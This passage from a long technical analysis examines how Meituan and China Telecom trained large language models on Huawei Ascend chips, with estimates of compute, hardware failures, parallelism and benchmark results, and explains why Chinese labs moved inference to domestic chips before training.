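Nugraha quotes a commenter who called the cluster "a tiny tiny system" beside the millions of GPUs at OpenAI. The commenter also counted 1,024 superpods, apparently by treating each of the 48 machines as a single chip. The comparison with OpenAI is reasonable, but the cluster was large for a Chinese lab. In 16-bit arithmetic, 50,000 910C dies have about the same peak speed as 19,000 H800s, more than nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

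A more serious doubt is whether Meituan started from random parameters or continued training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in which case much of the training would probably have been on Nvidia chips. LongCat-2.0 is nearly the same size as V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, and its attention mechanism develops an earlier DeepSeek design. But DeepSeek published V4's weights on 24 April and Owl Alpha was answering users within days, so Meituan didn't have time to put 35 trillion tokens through V4-Pro. LongCat-2.0 also has parts that would be hard to copy from V4, such as the large lookup table and "zero-computation" experts, which return a token unchanged so that the model does less arithmetic on easy tokens.

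It would be harder to rule out that Meituan reused parameters from its own earlier LongCat-Flash, which it had pretrained on tens of thousands of accelerators of an unnamed make. According to 杨, Meituan says it pretrained LongCat-2.0 from scratch, and only early checkpoints could prove it. Even if Meituan reused some parameters, training on 35 trillion tokens would still be a full-scale pretraining run on the new cluster.

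### The weights and the scores

At the launch, nobody outside Meituan could examine the model's weights, and The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that this made Meituan's claims hard to verify. Meituan released them on 6 July for free commercial use. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their chips could run the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). As with V4, the chip makers' support is evidence about inference and doesn't establish which chips the model was trained on.

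Meituan also provides software for serving the model on Ascend chips. The setup Nugraha lists uses 192 chips in 12 servers, with 64 for processing prompts and 128 for generating answers. The smallest Nvidia setup is one server with eight B300s. The Ascend version may be designed for many more users at once, so these figures aren't a direct comparison of the chips.

Meituan released the weights in 16-bit format, along with a compressed 8-bit version. A lab that trained on 910Cs, which have no native FP8 support, would naturally end up with 16-bit weights, but so would many labs that use Nvidia chips.

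With the weights public, outsiders can test the model, and their results are well below Meituan's. Meituan reports 88.9% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while LLMBase lists a score of 78.0% from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Different settings might explain part of the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Meituan gives LongCat-2.0 59.5%, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. Meituan ran LongCat's tests itself and took most of its competitors' scores from their own reports.

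Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into one index. LongCat-2.0 scored 33.5 in July, but Opper's *LongCat 2.0* gives 19.7 for September. The model's scores on the individual tests held steady or rose between the two listings, so Artificial Analysis probably changed how it calculates the index. Willison (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.2 and an updated V4-Pro both scored 53, and that a version of Alibaba's Qwen with only 27 billion parameters scored 52. LongCat-2.0 is far behind all three on either score.

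The low scores aren't evidence that the chips damaged the model. Meituan formed the LongCat team only in 2023, and its data and post-training may be weaker than those of its rivals. Developers who used Owl Alpha for long programming jobs often found it reliable, though others complained that it ignored instructions. But LongCat-2.0 is a top Chinese model only in size, so Shen's statement of 17 June may still have been true after the model's release.

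## China Telecom's models, from TeleChat to Xing4

China Telecom, a state-owned phone carrier, has trained language models on Huawei's Ascend chips since at least 2024. Unlike Meituan, it names its chip maker in its technical reports, and it describes faults and tuning methods in some detail. Huawei engineers helped throughout, so China Telecom had more support than most customers get.

### TeleChat2 and its hardware failures

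The company trained its first TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, describe the move to a Shanghai cluster of about 8,000 Ascend chips for the next generation. The largest TeleChat2 model, released in 2024, is dense and has 115 billion parameters. The team pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens with Huawei's MindSpore framework:

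*6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is about twice as many as DeepSeek V3 used. The chips were in Huawei's Atlas 900 A2 system, eight to a server, so they were almost certainly 910Bs.

The MFU was 36.3% on 512 chips and 34.1% on 6,144, so the much larger cluster was only slightly less efficient. Huawei claims 52% for Pangu Ultra, a slightly bigger dense model probably trained on the same chip. If the two teams counted operations in the same way, Huawei's engineers got about 50% more computation out of each chip than China Telecom's did. At a peak of 376 TFLOPS per chip and an MFU of 34.1%, pretraining the 115-billion-parameter model on 6,144 chips would have taken about 101 days.

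Wang and colleagues also list 184 hardware failures during pretraining. Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for the cables between servers, caused 36 of them, and the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory caused 33. Only eight were failures of the AI processors themselves, though another 57 come under "others".

The team reports weekly uptime of over 99%, a longest uninterrupted session of 288 hours and an average of four days between core hardware failures. At that rate, 184 failures would take two years, so the average must leave out many of them, perhaps those from the early months or those that didn't stop the run. The engineers still had trouble interpreting error codes and finding the machine where a chain of errors had begun.

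The resulting model performed respectably on benchmarks. Before post-training, it scored 81.0 on MMLU, higher than the 77.2 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. But on the harder MMLU-Pro it scored only 53.2, lower than Qwen's 63.8. T1, a reasoning model with the same number of parameters, scored 94.0 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 97.2 for DeepSeek R1.

### TeleChat3-MoE

*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes three mixture-of-experts models with 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. According to the report, the team trained the series entirely on Ascend chips, using 8,192 for the largest model. The report covers engineering and has no section on how well the models perform.

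Its most striking result is a 25–30% increase in throughput on 4,096 Ascend chips, which came from adjusting a power-saving feature. The feature lowers a chip's clock speed when its operations stay very short, which is meant to save power when the chip has little work. Mixture-of-experts models perform many short operations when they send tokens to experts and combine the results, so the chips were slowing down during training. The team fixed this by changing the threshold in the chips' firmware. About a third of the authors work for Huawei. A lab without that connection might have taken much longer to find the cause, and might not have been able to change the firmware.

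The team also had trouble moving between platforms, much as Ant did. Before one run on thousands of chips, the loss differed between two kinds of hardware. The first loss value matched, so the forward pass was correct, but the backward pass didn't match. The engineers traced the problem to the two frameworks' different handling of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues don't name the other hardware.

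### Shaping Xing4 to the 910C

China Telecom released the first Xing4 model, with 29 billion parameters, in September 2026. In November it released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and can handle a million tokens of text at once. In *TeleChat to Xing4*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain how the company's Xingchen AGI Lab built the series with Huawei and Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. They write that the larger model was pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore. According to 凤凰网科技, the paper came out a day after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad.

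The 910C's cube units are fast at matrix multiplication, but its vector units and memory bandwidth are weaker. The team compared two shapes for the model with this in mind:

| | Narrow and deep | Wide and shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts chosen per token | 6 | 8 |
| Training throughput | baseline | about 10% higher |

Both versions have 256 experts per layer, and the number of layers times the expert width is the same (60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048), so the experts hold almost the same total number of parameters. Each layer also requires normalization, routing and data movement, which depend on the vector units and memory. Removing 15 layers reduces that work, while wider experts give the cube units larger matrices to multiply. After simulating thousands of designs, Huawei had also favored a wider, shallower shape for Pangu Ultra MoE.

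Hu and colleagues measured the 10% gain during real training, though they don't give the size of the cluster. They write that the wider design preserves quality, but they compare only speed.

The 285-billion-parameter model also connects its layers in an unusual way. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to one running set of numbers for each token, but Xing4 keeps several of these sets, called streams, and mixes them between layers. *cmHC* (2026), a paper from the same lab with Huawei co-authors, deals with how strongly to mix the streams, which behave like separate models if they hardly mix and become copies of one another if they mix too much.

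With four streams and a setting of 0.97, the method guarantees that every new stream takes at least 1% from each old stream. This mixing shrinks the differences between streams by at least 4% per layer. After 45 layers, mixing alone would leave at most 16% of the original difference (0.96⁴⁵ ≈ 0.16), so the researchers apply the method only to the early layers. They also wrote merged routines for Ascend that cut the time this step takes by up to 44.8%.

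### Sharding in place of pipeline stages

Pipeline stages would make a 285-billion-parameter model fit into the chips' memory, but at the cost of idle time. For the four stages and eight small batches in one of the team's tests, the formula used for Pangu Ultra gives:

*idle share = (4 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1 + 8) ≈ 27%*

Hu and colleagues replaced the stages with "hybrid sharding". Inside a supernode, they divide each layer's parameters among the chips. Just before a layer runs, the chips collect the missing parameters from one another over the supernode's fast links. The chips discard these after the calculation, so each needs memory only for its own share and the layers it is working on. Because the model no longer has to be split by layer to fit in memory, every chip can run all the layers in order, without waiting for other stages.

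The links between supernodes are slower, so the team doesn't send parameters across them at every layer. Each supernode keeps a complete copy of the model, spread over its chips, and works on different texts. The supernodes exchange only gradients, in large batches. During the backward pass, they do this while the chips calculate, collect the next layer's parameters and combine the previous layer's gradients.

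The standard PyTorch version of this method copies many small blocks of parameters into one buffer, sends it and then unpacks it, because a few large transfers are usually more efficient than many small ones. The links inside a supernode make small transfers fast enough that the team could skip the copying and send each block directly.

The team timed three arrangements of the 285-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips:

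| Arrangement | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|
| Four pipeline stages | 36.4 |
| Four stages, with two separate stretches of layers per chip | 34.2 |
| Hybrid sharding, no stages | 31.8 |

Going from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds raises throughput by about 14.5%, but the abstract gives 16.1%. The difference may be a rounding error, since 凤凰网科技 reports that engineers described the change as 36 seconds to 31, which would be a 16.1% increase.

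The choice of baseline matters more than this discrepancy, because China Telecom had already used the second arrangement for TeleChat2, and sharding raises throughput by only 7.5% over that arrangement. Eliminating a 27% idle share should have cut the step from 36.4 seconds to about 26.5, but the extra communication apparently used up around half of that saving.

### More gains, and a low speed on long texts

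Muon, the optimizer the team used, has to process each parameter matrix as a whole, but sharding leaves each chip with only a piece. At first, every chip that held part of a matrix assembled the whole matrix and did the same calculation. The team then assigned each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation and sends the others their parts of the result. This cut the step from 31.8 to 28.9 seconds.

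The team also changed which intermediate results it kept for the backward pass and which it recalculated, by comparing the time each took to compute with the memory it used. The slowest operation in one layer took 38 milliseconds and produced 193 megabytes, while another took 13 milliseconds and produced 516, so keeping the first result saves much more time per megabyte. This change reduced the step time from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds.

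The largest gain came from the part of the model that selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The team ran that part's backward pass one layer at a time instead of holding all its data until the main model's backward pass had finished. This change alone reduced the 28.9 seconds to 24.5.

Hu and colleagues don't report MFU, but their test allows a rough calculation of the speed of each chip. Each step covered 16 texts of 262,144 tokens:

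*6 × 17 billion × 16 × 262,144 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations*

*4.3 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 31.8 seconds ÷ 1,024 chips ≈ 13 TFLOPS per chip*

That is less than 4% of even a single die's peak. The formula leaves out attention, which is a large part of the computation with such long texts. In the layer the team profiled, selecting earlier tokens and attending to them took 73 of 115 milliseconds. Labs usually do most of their pretraining on much shorter texts (8,000 tokens for TeleChat2), so the full run was probably much faster. But sparse attention on long texts evidently ran slowly on the 910C, as the Shenzhen team had found when post-training DeepSeek V4.

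### Reserving CPU cores

The servers' CPUs can delay training, as they did with Pangu Ultra MoE. If a logging or monitoring program takes over a CPU core when training needs it, an accelerator gets its instructions late and the other chips have to wait for it. The team reserved some cores for training and moved system services to others.

This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192. A larger cluster should gain more because it has more servers that could delay a step. If each server had a 0.1% chance of causing a delay in any one step, delays would affect about 6% of steps with 64 servers and 64% with 1,024 servers. Liu and colleagues had reported gains of 10–15% from similar measures with TeleChat3 on large clusters.

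Very few of the published gains were measured on the full cluster:

| Change | Reported gain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting earlier tokens and sharing the selection between layers | up to 4.68 times faster processing of prompts | Huawei's simulator, for 32 cards |
| 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones | about 10% more training throughput | real training, cluster size not given |
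| Hybrid sharding instead of pipeline stages | 14.5% or 16.1% more throughput | 1,024-chip test |
| One chip per matrix in the optimizer | 9.1% less time per step | 1,024-chip test |
| Choosing which results to recalculate | 6.9% less time per step | 1,024-chip test |
| Earlier backward pass for the token selector | 15.2% less time per step | 1,024-chip test |
| Reserved CPU cores | 5–10% more throughput | full 8,192-card cluster |

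Hu and colleagues warn that the simulated result may be better than a real service would achieve. The result also concerns inference, so it is not evidence of how fast the model trained.

### The November livestream

Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei discussed the project in a livestream on 28 November. 量子位, a technology site that co-hosted the event, published one account, *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), and 凤凰网科技 carried another.

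The two accounts give different figures for availability, the share of time the cluster could do useful work. 量子位 reports more than 96% and says recovery from faults fell from three hours to minutes. 凤凰网科技 reports that availability rose from 81.8% to 99.1% after inspections found over 150 hidden problems before the cluster was handed over. Over a 60-day run, 96% would mean losing 2.4 days and 99.1% about 13 hours. One figure may be an average and the other the latest result, or they may describe different clusters.

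量子位 also reports that the 910C cluster initially reached 60% of the training efficiency of Nvidia hardware with equal computing power, and later 93%. "Equal computing power" presumably means the same theoretical peak. A 910C card has about 76% of an H800's 16-bit peak, so 93% would make each card about 71% as fast as an H800. The real gap could be wider, because the H800 can also train in FP8. 量子位 doesn't say which Nvidia chip, model or number format the engineers used in their comparison.

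The rise from 60% to 93% is also hard to reconcile with the other published gains. It is a relative improvement of 55%, while 量子位 puts the combined effect of the changes to the training system at 15–30%. Faster low-level routines might account for the rest, but nobody outside China Telecom and Huawei has the measurements to check.

### Low loss and poor scores at a trillion parameters

China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter Xing4 model on Ascend. According to 量子位, it at one point had a lower loss than the 285-billion-parameter model but did worse on benchmarks. A larger model with a lower loss should normally do better.

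The engineers traced the problem to a mismatch between the program that trained the model and the one that ran it, like the mismatches Ant had dealt with in Ring-1T. The two programs' results differed by about 1%, a difference the team had tolerated in the smaller model. If every layer's result were 1% too large, the error after 60 layers would be about 82%. Real errors partly cancel out, but in a mixture-of-experts model even a small error can send a token to a different expert.

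The team compared the training and inference programs' calculations layer by layer, first in the experts and then in attention, until the difference was below 8 × 10⁻⁸, about the size of the rounding error in a 32-bit number. The benchmark scores then returned to normal. The published account doesn't specify which program was at fault. If it was the inference program, the model may have been sound and the earlier benchmark results misleading.

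Ant's system was built around Nvidia's software, so this weakness isn't peculiar to Ascend. It is still a good example of a fault that can go unnoticed when the loss curve is smooth. 量子位 also reports that some training data caused spikes in the trillion-parameter run, although it had caused no trouble in the smaller one.

The engineers called training at this scale "no-man's land", which is a little surprising because Liu and colleagues had described a 1.1-trillion-parameter TeleChat3 model a year earlier. That model's training run may have been too short to expose these problems.

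### How good the evidence is

China Telecom's claim to have pretrained Xing4 on Ascend is much better supported than most. The company has published three technical reports on its Ascend work since 2025, and they describe problems specific to the hardware, such as a clock speed that dropped during short operations. It also clearly has the chips, since its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said on 4 December that it had six domestic clusters in the 10,000-card class, according to 凤凰网科技. He also described training on Chinese chips as a firm company policy, which gives China Telecom a reason to advertise its successes and play down any use of Nvidia.

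The livestream showed the monitoring screen for the trillion-parameter run, including the training status and alerts about faulty machines. This is good evidence that a large run was in progress, but viewers couldn't confirm from the screen which chips it used. It was also a different run from the one that produced Xing4.1-Preview.

The main gap is that Hu and colleagues give no token count, running time or MFU for the full 285-billion-parameter run, although the company had published two of those three for TeleChat2. Pretraining the model on 30 trillion tokens would have taken 8,192 chips about 65 days if each ran at 67 TFLOPS, the speed implied by Meituan's figures. The claim is therefore feasible, but readers can't check how efficient the run was.

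The number of chips is slightly uncertain. Hu and colleagues write "8,192 Ascend 910C cards", while 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) cites a Huawei statement that gives 8,192 NPUs. Huawei's software counts each of a card's two dies as an NPU, so the cluster may have had only 4,096 physical cards. The monitoring screen may also count dies. 凤凰网科技 describes more than 10,000 chips in several hundred servers, or over ten per server, and a 910C server has eight cards but 16 dies.

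*TeleChat to Xing4* has no benchmark scores for the model, but SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking project, ranked Xing4.1-Preview joint third for agent tasks in November, with 96.2 points. The joint leaders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had 96.6. Xing4.1-Preview also came third for programming with 73.3, ten points ahead of a version of V4-Flash. Several of these rivals are the smaller models in their families, so the ranking doesn't establish that Xing4 matches China's best models. *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (谭, 2026) attributes the scores to data supplied by China Telecom.

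凤凰网科技 also tried the model on five tasks, including emergency planning for an online shop that had run out of stock. The reviewer praised its planning but found that details were sometimes inconsistent when it wrote several long documents at once. With only five tasks and no rival model for comparison, this is weak evidence. China Telecom has published the weights in both MindSpore and PyTorch formats, so other testers can run the model on Nvidia or Ascend chips.

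## Why inference moved to domestic chips before training did

China Telecom pretrained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend chips, but the finished model fits in the memory of a single server. According to Blablová and Rahman, by July 2025 many Chinese teams were running finished models on Ascend and keeping their limited Nvidia chips for large training runs. ByteDance and Tencent had both mentioned plans to do this, and Huawei said it was concentrating on the inference market.

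### Memory and memory bandwidth

V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4, has 284 billion parameters. The table shows how much memory it needs and how many 64 GB devices that would fill. A device here is a 910B or one of the two dies in a 910C card.

| | Bytes per parameter | Total (GB) | 64 GB devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in 16-bit numbers | 2 | 568 | |
| Gradients, in 16-bit numbers | 2 | 568 | |
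| Optimizer's high-precision copy of the parameters | 4 | 1,136 | |
| Optimizer's two running averages | 8 | 2,272 | |
| **Training, total** | **16** | **4,544** | **71** |
| **Serving, 8-bit parameters** | **1** | **284** | **5** |
| **Serving, 4-bit parameters** | **0.5** | **142** | **3** |

These figures are minimums. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) lists the 8-bit version at about 300 GB, probably because some parts keep more precision. Training also needs room for intermediate results, and serving needs room for a cache of each user's earlier tokens. vLLM's setup guide, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, lists a minimum of 2,048 GB (sixteen 910C cards) to serve a 4-bit version of the larger model, although its parameters take up only about 800 GB. That is still only about a twelfth of the 25,600 GB that V4-Pro's training state occupies.

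A 10,000-chip cluster has plenty of memory for both training and inference, but a lab has to split the model into more pieces, so the chips spend more time exchanging results.

Ascend chips are also better suited to inference than to training because memory bandwidth often limits decoding, and a 910C card reads 3.2 TB/s, almost as much as an H800's 3.35. Training depends more on arithmetic speed. An H800 reaches about 1,980 TFLOPS in FP8, while the 910C, which has no native FP8, reaches about 752 in 16-bit numbers. On paper, a 910C therefore has 96% of an H800's bandwidth for decoding but only 38% of its arithmetic speed for a lab that trains in FP8. The lack of FP8 matters less for serving because the 910C can use 8-bit integers instead. Huawei found that R1 running in 8-bit integers was about as accurate on 16 benchmarks as DeepSeek's own service.

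### Waiting for the slowest chip

If one chip in a 10,000-chip training run overheats and drops to 80% of its normal speed, the other 9,999 have to wait for it at every step. Each step then takes 25% longer, and the run loses as much computing as 2,000 chips normally provide.

If the same 10,000 chips serve users in independent groups of eight, the slow chip delays only its own group. That group loses 20% of its capacity, but it is one of 1,250, so the whole service loses 0.016%.

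Real inference groups are often larger. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.1* includes a launch command that spreads an 8-bit model over 16 devices, and Meituan's Ascend setup for LongCat-2.0 uses 192. Chips within a group wait for one another, but even with groups of 192, one slow chip would reduce the service's capacity by only about 0.4%.

The groups also don't need to exchange data with one another, whereas copies of a model in training have to combine their gradients at every step. For V4-Flash, the gradients total 568 GB.

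### Failures and restarts

The same arithmetic applies to breakdowns:

*time between failures = average running time per failure for one chip ÷ number of chips*

We assume that each chip, with its share of cables and other server parts, fails once in 80,000 hours, or about nine years. China Telecom's figures for TeleChat2 suggest a similar rate, with 184 hardware failures on 6,144 chips in a run that would have taken about 101 days.

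*8 chips: 80,000 ÷ 8 = 10,000 hours, or about 14 months*

*10,000 chips: 80,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8 hours*

When a training run fails, it restarts from its last checkpoint. If the lab saves one every 30 minutes, it loses 15 minutes of work on average. If it then needs 30 minutes to find the fault, replace the machine and reload the model, all 10,000 chips have lost 45 minutes, or 7,500 chip-hours. With a failure every eight hours, this uses up about 9% of the cluster's time. China Telecom's recoveries took three hours at first, before it cut them to minutes. With a three-hour recovery, the loss would be about 30%.

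An inference fleet of the same size breaks down just as often, but each failure stops only one group of chips. If a group of eight chips is idle for 30 minutes, the fleet loses four chip-hours. Another group has to restart any answers that were in progress, so those users wait longer.

Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself. If training pauses during each save, then, leaving out the restart:

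*share of time lost ≈ save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)*

A lab loses the least time when the interval between saves equals √(2 × save time × time between failures). Ant needed 269 seconds to save Ling-1T before it improved its software, and 30 seconds afterward. With a failure every eight hours, the best interval would be 66 minutes at the slower speed, losing about 14% of the lab's time, and 22 minutes at the faster speed, losing under 5%.

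### Errors that stay in the model

A finished model's parameters don't change while it answers questions. A chip's miscalculation may spoil the rest of an answer, but the next answer starts from the same parameters. In training, small errors can build up from step to step, as Ant found when it moved runs between chips.

Rounding can even stop a parameter from changing. BF16, a common 16-bit training format, can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. If the training program adds 0.001 to a parameter of 1 a thousand times, the result should be 2, but each sum rounds back to 1. Labs avoid this by keeping the optimizer's high-precision copy of the parameters, which is one reason training takes so much memory. Serving requires far less precision. Models still work when most of their parameters are stored as 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values.

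A served model is also easier to check. Engineers can give the same prompt to it and to a trusted version on Nvidia chips, then compare the results layer by layer. Yu recommends this because many of the hardest bugs in his Ascend deployment corrupted numbers without causing a crash. One appeared only when the model was split into successive stages on different chips. The software merged several separate sets of numbers that V4 passes between layers and copied the result back into all of them, so the service kept running but gave worse answers.

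A lab has no trusted copy to check a model against while it is still training, unless it pays for the run twice. Ant and DeepSeek both compared smaller models on different hardware or number formats. This is a sensible substitute, but it won't catch an error that appears only at full scale or after a month of training.

### Fewer operations, and fixed ones

Inference consists of the forward pass and some bookkeeping for users' requests. Training adds the optimizer, the gradient exchange, the checkpoint system and a backward version of nearly every operation, and all of them have to work together. The backward pass can also be much harder to write well than the forward pass, as the Shenzhen team found with V4's sparse attention.

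Engineers serving a finished model know every operation and matrix size it will need, so they can spend weeks tuning a few routines. A lab designing a new model keeps changing those details, and every change can expose another missing or slow routine. In its June 2026 post on that project, the Shenzhen government compared inference to a one-way road and training to a road with "complex flyovers and loops" (Feng's translation). It said training involved several times as much computing and communication.

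Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia introduced CUDA. Developers reported frequent crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their training code. This can work for a few large customers, but smaller labs can't count on the same help.

### Where a lab can afford to take the risk

Cheap, slow chips are better value for inference than for training. Blablová and Rahman compare a 910B at about $16,000 with an H100 at $44,000 and find that both offered the same arithmetic per dollar when new. For the same money, a company can buy nearly three times as many 910Bs and use them to run more groups of chips for inference. If it trains on them instead, it gets the same theoretical speed as with H100s, but has more chips that can fail or run slowly.

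A lab can test inference on domestic chips by sending them 1% of its traffic and comparing the answers, then easily switch back if something goes wrong. A failed pretraining run can waste months. At 7 yuan per chip per hour, the price Ant gave for what was probably a 910B, two months on 10,000 chips would cost about 100 million yuan ($15 million). The delay to a flagship model could easily cost more than that. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and never released a model by that name.

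So a lab with some Nvidia chips is better off keeping them for training, and Beijing's policy also favors this split. Officials encourage companies to buy domestic chips (AP, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026) and must approve imports even of Nvidia chips that American rules permit (劉, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, 2026). Buying Ascend chips for inference lets a company satisfy officials without relying on those chips to train its next model.

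iFlytek, Huawei and China Telecom say they were pretraining large models on domestic chips by 2025, when most labs with a supply of Nvidia chips were still using those. Technical obstacles made training on domestic chips slow and expensive, but these three companies had less choice or more to gain. iFlytek couldn't legally buy modern Nvidia chips without a license, Huawei had its own chips to sell, and China Telecom is a state company with a policy of training on Chinese hardware.

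### Serving models on Ascend was hard too

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two services on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One used an 8-bit version of V4-Flash to grade tens of thousands of answers from each of 20 language models. The other ran a version of V4-Flash that could also process images. His account from July 2026 is useful because he wasn't selling the chips or the models.

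Neither service worked at first. Yu had to make 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that connects the popular vLLM serving program to Huawei's chips. Several bugs didn't appear at startup because the startup test followed a different code path from real requests. The plug-in's developers had mostly tested features separately, and combinations that are routine on Nvidia hardware crashed. Yu turned off several features meant to speed up the services.

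Under sustained load, the chips sometimes tried to read from invalid memory addresses, which crashed the program. The error messages were too cryptic to trace the fault from, so Yu set up a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. This works well for grading answers, but on a 10,000-chip training run, faults like this would stop every chip.

The grading service was also fastest with only about four streams of requests. At six, total throughput fell and dozens of requests were waiting. (A stream must have carried several requests at once, since six single requests can't form a queue of dozens, so this doesn't mean that the server could handle only four users.)

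Both services eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on the 900 validation questions of MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, and 48.0% on a harder version. Both scores were at least as high as in its original framework, which Yu takes as confirmation that the numbers were right. The results rule out serious corruption, but a score on 900 questions has a margin of error of about three points, so a small error could have gone unnoticed.

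Yu warns that he tested two demanding models on one server with one generation of software, and measured speed only roughly. Performance can also improve quickly after a model is released. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks V4's inference performance after its release and reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days.

### DeepInfer

DeepSeek, which has a strong engineering team, says it already handles a large volume of user traffic for V4.1-Flash on Huawei's newer 950DT chips. On 1 December 2026 it published the Ascend code for DeepInfer, the program that runs its service.

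DeepSeek's figures cover two hours of that service, with an average input of about 98,000 tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, gives the details:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the first token | 277 milliseconds | – |
| Time within which 90% of requests got a first token | 459 milliseconds | – |
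| Output speed for each request | 138 tokens per second | – |
| Revenue per card per hour, at 80% load | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

The time to the first token is so short because most of the input was already in the cache, as TechNode notes. This is normal for AI agents, which send the same long history again with each small addition. A new 98,000-token document would take much longer. If V4.1-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, as V4-Flash does, processing that many tokens takes at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about six seconds of work for one chip at 425 TFLOPS.

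The figure of 118 yuan per card per hour is DeepSeek's sales at off-peak prices, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026), so it isn't profit. At that rate, a card would bring in 120,000 yuan, the price of a 910B, in about six weeks. The 950DT presumably costs more, and the calculation leaves out electricity, servers, staff and periods of low demand.

赵 infers that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer also supports that generation. If so, one Nvidia chip earned as much as 2.7 Ascend 950DTs. The B200 has roughly five times the 950DT's 16-bit arithmetic speed but only twice its memory bandwidth, so a ratio of 2.7 is consistent with a service that spends much of its time reading memory.

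Outsiders can measure DeepInfer's speed because the published version runs offline jobs, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, but they can't check DeepSeek's traffic or revenue. Chu also quotes a commentator who called the service an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips", though DeepInfer only serves models and doesn't train them.

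### What the shipment figures add

The market researcher IDC counted the accelerators that each company shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000, or 34% of the market, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from just over 300,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Chi and Xu put the total at about 2.008 million.

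This is a large change from 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs and Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. AP wrote in June that Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in China, but Nvidia was still the largest single supplier.

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC doesn't specify which products make up Nvidia's share. Assuming Huawei's shipments were all 910Cs, the combined 16-bit peak of Nvidia's shipments would be less than a quarter of Huawei's if they were all H20s, and more than 1.5 times Huawei's if they were all H200s.

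The published totals also don't separate training from inference. IDC's figures support only the market-share claim in the July headline *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). A lab can also keep training on Nvidia chips it bought years ago, which don't appear in new shipments.

### Reinforcement learning as a mixed workload

Reinforcement learning is a good test of the explanation because it combines inference and training. Generating an attempt at a task is inference and takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, while training on it takes about 6. If the lab trains on every attempt, generation accounts for about a quarter of the arithmetic.

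Generation takes a larger share of the chip-time than of the arithmetic, because decoding keeps the arithmetic units less busy. In Huawei's tests, a 910C card running R1 generated 1,943 tokens per second, or about 144 TFLOPS. The Shenzhen team's training software reached about 257 TFLOPS per card with V4-Pro. At those speeds, generation would take 37% of the chip-time, or 54% if the lab threw away half of the attempts.

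If the arguments about memory, waiting and failures are right, domestic chips should take over generating attempts for reinforcement learning before they take over the rest of training. Attempts can run in small separate groups, and a crash loses only the attempts in progress. MiniMax's account of M4 fits this prediction. The company says cheap decoding on domestic chips made large-scale reinforcement learning possible.

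The argument about numerical error applies less well here. The training software needs the probability the model gave each token it wrote, and a different chip may calculate a slightly different one. If the two differ by 1% per token, random differences would typically change the probability of a 1,000-token answer by about 37%, and differences all in the same direction would change it by a factor of about 21,000. Ordinary users would never notice such a mismatch, but it can make the model learn the wrong thing. Labs can recalculate the probabilities with the training software or correct for the difference, but both take extra work.

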